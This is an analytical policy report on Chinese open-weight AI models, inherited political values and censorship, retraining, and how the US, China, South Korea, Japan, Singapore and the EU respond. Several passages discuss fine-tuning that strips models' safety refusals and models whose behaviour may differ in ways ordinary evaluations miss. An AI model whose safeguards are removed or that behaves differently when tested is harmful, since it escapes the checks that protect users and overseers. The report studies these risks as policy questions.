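The Chinese government denies the massacre of 1989, when its army killed protesters in and around Tiananmen Square. CBS News describes Qwen as having "no memory" of the place. Correcting the facts works well here, and an answer can still say that the number of deaths is uncertain, with estimates ranging from the hundreds to several thousand. Adapting the model to the Chinese public would be a poor reason for silence, because many people didn't choose to avoid the subject; censorship kept them from learning about it. A user may ask for a short answer, or for a novel in which the massacre never happened, but neither request makes a denial true.

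Facts settle part of the dispute over Taiwan's status, such as who governs the island. Whether Taiwan ought to be a separate state is a question of values, and governments also disagree about its legal status. A model that matched local public opinion would give opposite answers in Taipei and Beijing, so the best long answer describes the main positions and who holds them. But on a shipping form or in an article about tea, the model has to write one name. "Taiwan" alone, without "province of China" or "country" after it, asserts the least. Beijing would still object to some uses of it, so even this default has to be defended as fair, since it won't satisfy everyone.

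Thai law punishes insulting the king with three to fifteen years in prison. A company that serves users in Thailand has to consider the law and the danger to its customers, and a model can reasonably warn a user there about the risk. Neither reason applies to a user in Chile, yet a refusal trained into the weights affects users in both countries. A filter applied only in Thailand is therefore easier to justify than a change to the weights, especially if the service admits that the law is the reason and does not pretend the criticism is wrong.

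Following every law written to apply abroad would be unworkable. Lopez notes in *The Role of AI in Enforcing China's Ethnic Unity Law* that China's law, on paper, holds anyone liable for undermining ethnic unity, including foreigners outside China. A developer who followed all such laws everywhere would let the most restrictive government control everyone's answers.

**Free markets and state planning.** The case for replacing Chinese values with Western ones is weakest here, because people in every Western country disagree about how much the state should own or direct. The fairest approach is for the model to set out several views without treating every claim as equally sound. Advocates of central planning have to account for the tens of millions of deaths in the Great Leap Forward famine, and advocates of free markets have to account for financial crises. Testers can also build a preference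 into their tests on this subject. Ozerov counts an answer as leaning toward China if it takes a normative stance in favour of government authority, but many voters in democracies take that stance on some questions.

### Does inheriting foreign values wrong anyone?

Foreign influence is not wrong in itself. People read foreign books and sometimes change their minds, and a country can adopt as its own a norm that began elsewhere. A norm is shared when people accept it knowing where it came from and remain free to reject it, but imposed when they cannot detect it or have no practical way to refuse it.

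Consent is limited at each stage. A downstream developer agrees to use the original model but cannot know everything it is accepting without seeing the training data. Willison (2025) discusses Nathan Lambert's argument that closed training data is the root problem, because nobody can rule out an "indirect influence of Chinese values on Western business systems" by examining the weights. The developer's customers usually agree to even less, since they may not know that the product is built on a foreign model, as with Rakuten AI 3.0.

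Disclosing the original model and the teacher helps customers and researchers choose what to test. Disclosure would be more useful if the developer also listed the subjects it retrained and the tests it ran in the customers' language. But disclosure does not make a false statement acceptable. A denial that Uyghurs were held in camps wrongs the people it describes, whatever the user has agreed to.

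The power to change a model is an argument for open weights. A foreign company that controls a closed model can change the model's values without asking anyone, whereas a developer who has the weights can keep a version they trust or retrain it. But only people with the skills, data and money to retrain a model have that power. A pupil who gets a slanted answer from a school's AI tutor doesn't gain any control just because someone else could have retrained the tutor.

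### Do American models export values too?

Western critics focus on censorship in Chinese models, but some people in Southeast Asia argue that American AI is just as bad, according to The Wire China. Chinese state media promote open models as an alternative to "hegemonic" American systems. They have an obvious interest in the argument, but there is evidence for part of it. American models often reflect views common in the United States, and so do some Indian models. *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, by Haslett, Huang and colleagues, compared American and Chinese models with people from both countries and concluded that American values persist even in the Chinese models. Beijing's political restrictions evidently don't make all of a model's other values Chinese.

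One reply is that the United States has no general law requiring chatbots to defend its government. This matters for judging the developers, since training a model to deny an atrocity is worse than failing to notice that it assumes an American family life. It matters less to a user in Jakarta who gets advice unsuited to her family, because the advice affects her the same way whether or not anyone intended it.

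Another reply is that some so-called American values, such as a right not to be tortured, have supporters everywhere. This is a good defence of those values, but not of a habit of putting individual choice before family duty. The comparison also depends on who can change the model, since users of a closed American model rely on its developer for any correction, while someone who downloads Qwen can at least try to make one.

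The charge that American models are "just as bad" is therefore more convincing for unexamined defaults than for the denial of documented events, and it doesn't excuse the Chinese models. A Malaysian developer has reason to test for both problems.

### Who is responsible for a derivative's values?

Suppose a Malaysian start-up retrains Qwen to write better Malay, and a publisher uses the retrained model in a school app. Pupils using the app read that nobody seriously disputes China's claims in the South China Sea, although Malaysia disputes them.

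Alibaba is responsible if it trained the model to give such answers. Legal pressure may reduce the blame, but the answers would still be Alibaba's work. Others were free to retrain the model, but that does not excuse Alibaba, since most people use models as released. Alibaba would not be responsible for a slant that the start-up added.

The start-up did not create the problem, but it sold a model to Malaysian customers and could easily have anticipated questions about the South China Sea. A downstream developer is responsible for the values it adds and for any it keeps that a reasonable test would have revealed. The publisher, as the deployer, knows its readers are children and chooses the instructions and filters, so it should have checked the answers for that use even if it could not retrain the model.

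Holding one of the three responsible in this way does not make the others less responsible, so one company's failure to test does not excuse another's. How responsible each is depends on what it knew, what it could change and how many people it reached. A hobbyist who shares an experimental model is therefore less responsible than a government that gives one to every school. The country of origin is a poor substitute for these questions. Albergotti asks what nationality an American model has if it learned from a Chinese model that had learned from an American one. That question may have no useful answer, but one can still ask who chose each set of training data and who checked the result.

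### When safety limits are as easy to remove

Retraining can easily remove a model's safety limits as well as its political censorship. Albergotti calls this a double-edged sword and thinks regulators should assume that powerful models will have few restrictions on their use.

A developer who considers most refusals paternalistic may not regret losing them. Nous Research even advertised Hermes 4 as "unencumbered by censorship". This position is consistent, but its defenders need to argue that answering the few dangerous requests would do little harm or that other safeguards can prevent that harm.

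Others want to remove only the restrictions they consider illegitimate. They can point to a real moral difference, since refusing to help with a biological weapon protects potential victims, while refusing to discuss Tiananmen protects a government from criticism. But fine-tuning can remove either kind of refusal, so they can welcome a particular use of retraining but have no reason to celebrate how easy retraining is in general. A developer who removes censorship should also check that the model still declines dangerous requests, as Microsoft tried to ensure with MAI-DS-R1.

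Making models harder to retrain would not resolve the conflict. A method that let Meta lock in a refusal to help with weapons could also let Alibaba lock in a refusal to discuss Tiananmen. Whether locking values in is riskier than leaving them open to change depends partly on what the model can do. If a small model adds little to what a determined attacker can already find, the freedom to correct its values probably matters more than protecting them. If a model can carry out serious cyberattacks, removing its safety limits could harm many people who had no say in the retraining.

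## What can governments and downstream developers do?

Governments have responded to foreign open models by testing them, banning them from public systems, paying for domestic ones, or funding companies to adapt them. Each response depends on an assumption about retraining. If a government also bans retrained models, it assumes that retraining cannot remove what it fears, or that nobody can prove it has. Governments that subsidize adapting a foreign model assume that the developer can remove whatever matters.

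### Official tests in the United States

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, calls for leading open models "founded on American values". It does not define these values, and elsewhere it tells federal agencies to buy only models free from "top-down ideological bias". The plan treats open models as a source of influence abroad, which makes sense only if downstream developers keep the values. Many probably would, because few of them try to change a model's values. But if one fine-tune can change the values in any open model, as Nous Research claims, a foreign government could replace the American ones as easily as Nous changed Qwen's.

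The plan also directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, to evaluate Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The ratio doesn't show how often this happened, since 4% against 1% and 40% against 10% both give that ratio.

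CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and that it was minimally censored in Spanish and Arabic. A developer in Mexico and one in Taiwan would therefore start with quite different problems, even though they had downloaded the same model.

More recent evaluations have focused on security. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers general ability, cyber skills, resistance to hijacking and safety limits, but not political answers. The joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyber skills. These evaluations do not support the claim in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security policy article, that CAISI has found each new Chinese model more closely aligned with the party. Kimi K2 Thinking's political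 score in Chinese was about the same as that of DeepSeek's older R1-0528, and the two evaluations from July 2026 have no political score.

CAISI ran these tests on the original models, so downstream developers can use the results to decide what to look for, but not to predict what will remain after retraining. CAISI warns in its GLM-5.2 assessment that people who run open weights themselves can get around the safety limits, and says it did not test versions with those limits removed. It also used the 8-bit weights, because Z.ai appears to serve that version. This is a good way to measure what users get, but anyone testing a derivative should also test the 16-bit version, given what happened to R1 1776.

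### The US debate over restrictions

As of late 2026, the United States has no general ban on Chinese open models. A panel of US agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. Stan (2026) reported in June, in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. A listing would make it harder for DeepSeek to buy American technology, but companies would still have their existing copies of its models.

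The argument became more heated in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and others published a letter on 24 July urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. NDTV Profit's *Kimi Effect?* notes that the letter does not mention China or Moonshot. The signatories argued that open models let organisations avoid depending on one provider and let researchers find weaknesses. They acknowledged that others can modify the weights after release, but presented this mainly as an advantage.

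According to the Chinese business site Huxiu, 133 organisations had signed by 28 July, and 179 start-ups had signed a separate letter warning that a blanket ban could put many of them out of business. Nearly half of the start-ups surveyed for the second letter had products running directly on Chinese open weights.

Many signatories also had money at stake. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their services. It also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic, which face price competition from Chinese models, were privately lobbying for restrictions, although OpenAI had signed the letter. According to the same report, the White House favoured bans on particular models over a blanket ban.

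Congress has concentrated on government use. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, describes two proposals:

- The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill from 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them.
- Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese companies, along with "derivative models" made by fine-tuning, distillation, quantisation or merging.

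The second proposal is the clearest example of a rule that gives no credit for retraining. It would cover a model whose weights or training outputs come substantially from a restricted one, so Arete-27B would be excluded however well it answered questions about China. The main argument for this approach is that a procurement officer cannot easily tell whether retraining has removed a model's values or only hidden them, and a company could otherwise get around the rule by making a few small changes and renaming the model.

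But the definition covers very different cases. Arete has Qwen's weights, whereas CTGT's student models had American weights and picked up no censorship from their Chinese teacher model. The rule might also cover NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which were trained on Qwen's answers, depending on how officials interpret "substantially". A rule about inherited values should distinguish between sharing weights, training on political answers and training on unrelated answers. There may be other reasons to combine them in a rule about security or dependence on China.

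On 20 November, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) lists among its findings that the models' behaviour can differ in ways "ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is true of any model, including American ones, so it is a good reason for caution in a power station but does not by itself show that Chinese models are worse.

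The administration has considered a milder measure, requiring American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to a November Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The aim was partly to discourage such use by embarrassing companies. Disclosure leaves the decision to customers, but they could not learn from the name "Qwen" on a website whether the company had retrained the model, or on what data.

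Just Security makes a similar objection to labels and proposes a different order: test the models publicly, turn the results into standards, then restrict models that fail. The article estimates that regular testing would cost $60 million a year. Of the American proposals, this one gives a downstream developer the best chance to show that retraining worked, because any model that met the standards would count as safe, whatever its origin. However, the proposed political standard covers only alignment with a foreign adversary, so a model with a strong American slant could pass. The article also recommends weakening China's AI developers directly, so its case for restrictions does not rest on test results alone.

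None of this was settled when Lau, Frame and colleagues reviewed November's events on 1 December 2026 (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Congress had not finished the defence bill, and Democrats, who had won both houses, were due to take control in January 2027.

### China's open models as foreign policy

The Chinese government presents open models as a shared resource. Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time in July 2026, promised support for open-source AI, and described AI as an "international public good". He also warned that unequal access could cause "new historical injustices" (Lim and Wen, 2026, *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*). On 16 July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will be headquartered in Shanghai.

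*China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) sets out the official case for open models. It argues that businesses get a capable model without paying to train one, organisations with private data can run it on their own servers, and poorer countries gain access to advanced technology. The Communist Party newspaper puts global downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion. The article says that the weights encode linguistic patterns, reasoning abilities and knowledge, but does not mention political positions.

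The practical benefits are real whatever China's motives. But the official case leaves out China's domestic content rules, which can also shape the models its companies publish abroad.

Critics see open release as a plan to make other countries dependent on China. The House Homeland Security Committee describes it as a deliberate, state-backed strategy and concludes that China has begun to make money from it. FuneralAI, a satirical Chinese blog about the AI industry, partly agrees. It argues that open release won Moonshot allies among American companies, which then defended Kimi K3 against a ban, and that American companies also pay Moonshot and Alibaba when they deploy the two firms' largest models. Neither argument is evidence that China releases models to spread its political views, since a company can want customers and influence without caring what users abroad read about Taiwan.

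China may also limit which open models its companies can release. Homeland Security Newswire reports that the planning ministry has linked open-source sharing to compliance systems, and that the national standards body has begun drafting rules on how developers release and reuse open models. If those rules required every open model to meet the domestic content standard, Chinese companies could no longer publish a less restricted version for foreign developers.

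Draft export controls published on 16 October 2026 go further. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model meets any of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.
- It has at least two trillion weights.
- It ranks among the world's ten best on a recognised measure.

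Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the draft exempts technology that is already public and that the ministry has described the controls as limited. Public consultation ended on 15 November. Releases of very large models continued around that time. People's Daily reported on 27 November that Moonshot had recently published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it called the world's largest open model.

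A developer that has already downloaded a model can keep using and retraining it whatever Beijing decides, but future models may not be released openly. Meinhardt and colleagues warned in 2025 that there was no guarantee that government support for open models would continue. A country that plans to retrain each new version of Qwen should therefore be able to move its training data and tests to another open model.

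### South Korea, Japan and Singapore

South Korea has the strictest rule on where a model's weights come from. In August 2025, its science ministry chose five teams to compete for public support to build national models. The teams could use published designs and code, but they had to train their own weights from scratch.

Disputes began when the teams published their first models. A critic accused the start-up Upstage of copying part of its Solar Open 100B from a model by the Chinese company Zhipu. He had found that one kind of weight, which scales signals inside the model, had very similar values in both. Upstage showed its training records in public, and the critic later apologised.

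The comparison was misleading because training usually starts all weights of this kind at 1 and often leaves them fairly close to a common value. If the weights in two unrelated models vary independently around 1 with a standard deviation *s*, their cosine similarity is about

1 / (1 + *s*²)

With *s* = 0.1, that gives 0.99, which looks like copying even though the models are unrelated. Investigators need to compare other weights too, or examine saved copies from earlier in training.

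The case against Naver, South Korea's largest internet company, was stronger. Naver acknowledged that its model used a component from Qwen that turns images into numbers, and in January 2026 the ministry eliminated the company for failing the independence requirement. That component probably had little effect on what the model wrote about politics. The rule was meant to secure independent technology, and treating it as a test of values would be a mistake.

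The rule that models be trained from scratch only partly protects against foreign values. It keeps out anything stored in a foreign developer's weights, but a model can still absorb assumptions from web text and synthetic answers, as the American lean of India's Krutrim-2 suggests.

Japan has been more flexible. Its economy ministry's GENIAC programme, launched in 2024, has supported models trained from scratch as well as the Rakuten and ABEJA models built on DeepSeek and Qwen. This spreads public money further and produces useful Japanese models sooner. But it relies on the companies to find and correct any unwanted values, and the evidence is that only some Japanese derivatives lose Qwen's framing. The government could require subsidised companies to name the original model and publish political tests in Japanese, which would cost very little compared with training.

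Singapore based its flagship SEA-LION model on Qwen mainly because of Qwen's language skills. People's Daily quotes Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, the national programme, as calling the collaboration with Alibaba an important step towards AI that better represents Southeast Asia. The article also says the model was pretrained on 36 trillion tokens, which is Alibaba's figure for Qwen3, so Alibaba chose nearly all the text it was trained on. Singapore's other versions, built on American models, would make it easier to change supplier.

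### When does a modifier become a provider in Europe?

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of *general-purpose AI models* (roughly, foundation models) to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open models are exempt from some of the documentation but still have to publish the summary.

A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. For the computing power used in the modification, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold of more than a third of that used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only its modification. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for most models is a third of 10²³ operations, the level at which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose. For the largest models,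 those presumed to pose systemic risks, it is a third of 10²⁵.

The rule of thumb used earlier for Arete-27B shows how far most value-changing projects fall below the threshold. If Alibaba pretrained Qwen3.8-27B on 36 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen3, the original training took

6 × 27 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations

The threshold is a third of that, or about 1.9 × 10²⁴. With the fixed amount of 10²³ instead, it is about 3.3 × 10²². The table compares three ways of retraining the same model.

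| Retraining | Operations | Share of the main threshold | Share of the fallback threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arete-27B, 105.6 million tokens in total | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 0.0009% | 0.05% |
| A run 100 times longer | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 0.09% | 5% |
| Continued pretraining on one trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10²³ | 8% | 490% |

Nous could have repeated its training run more than 100,000 times before reaching the main threshold. Generating the training answers and making failed attempts also take computing power, but not nearly enough to reach that threshold. Even training on a trillion tokens of new text would fall well short, unless the developer could not estimate the computing power used for the original training and had to use the fallback threshold.

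A company can therefore fine-tune a model to change its answers on every political subject without becoming the model's provider under this test. Under the Act's model rules, Alibaba would usually remain the provider of Qwen, and nobody would have to document the data used to change its values. The company that fine-tuned the model may still have duties for the product it builds, particularly in areas the Act classes as high-risk.

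The computing power used to modify a model is a reasonable guide to whether its abilities have greatly increased, but a poor guide to changes in its behaviour, as Arete shows. A low computing threshold would also burden thousands of small developers. The EU could keep its threshold and add a short disclosure duty for anyone who deliberately retrains a model on political or moral subjects and distributes it widely. Those subjects would be hard to define, since ordinary safety training might also qualify.

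### Choosing how to build

A downstream developer has four main options. The costs below are for a model with 27 billion weights and use the same assumptions as the earlier estimate for Arete. They leave out staff, data, failed attempts and testing, which can cost far more than the final run.

| Option | Computing cost of the main run | What the developer inherits | What outsiders can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
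| Train from scratch on 36 trillion tokens | About $12 million | Assumptions in web text and synthetic data | Saved copies and training records, if published |
| Start from a pretrained model | Less than $1,000 for two million example conversations of 1,000 tokens each | Knowledge and assumptions from pretraining, but few refusals | The original developer's own assistant, if it published one |
| Retrain a finished model | Less than $40 for a run like Arete's | Whatever the new training does not change | The model before and after retraining |
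| Choose another original | Cost of testing, plus any retraining | The other developer's values | Several originals on the same questions |

Training from scratch gives the most control, but only to a developer that can also collect and check the training text. Outsiders have no earlier version of the model to compare it with. The expense may still be worthwhile for a government that wants to keep the skills to build models.

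Starting from a pretrained model, as Sakana did with Namazu Small, is often the best compromise for a company with a capable training team, because the company chooses the assistant's behaviour itself. However, the low figure in the table covers only example answers, and reinforcement learning can cost much more. Some developers, such as OpenAI with its gpt-oss models, do not publish a pretrained version.

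Retraining a finished model is the cheapest way to get a capable assistant, but also the option most likely to leave old behaviour underneath the new. If the developer names the exact original model, however, anyone can run both and measure what changed. A well-documented derivative of Qwen may therefore give outsiders better evidence about its values than a national model whose maker publishes nothing about its training.

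Starting from a different base model can save work if the developer chooses it by testing rather than by nationality. In Estonia's propaganda test, for example, a Chinese model from Qwen did better than a French one from Mistral. American open models now include Meta's Muse Glimmer, NVIDIA's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam, although the House Homeland Security Committee found that the United States still lacked a competitive alternative at the price buyers want. Licences also affect the choice. According to Just Security, Kimi K3's licence requires larger companies that sell access to models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot.

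Using a closed American model through an online service avoids retraining but gives up most control over the model. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* describes how the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend foreign access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions. Neither the US nor the Chinese government can withdraw weights that a company has already stored on its own servers.

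Whichever option it chooses, a developer can make its claims easier to check by publishing a few details with the model. It should name the exact version of the original, including whether it was pretrained or post-trained, and every model that wrote or selected training answers. It should also release test results for each language and numerical precision it supports, and a sample of the political training data. This would help the regulated companies that, as Gorlla told Albergotti, are "stuck in paralysis" over models with Chinese origins, because their managers would have specific results to approve or reject.
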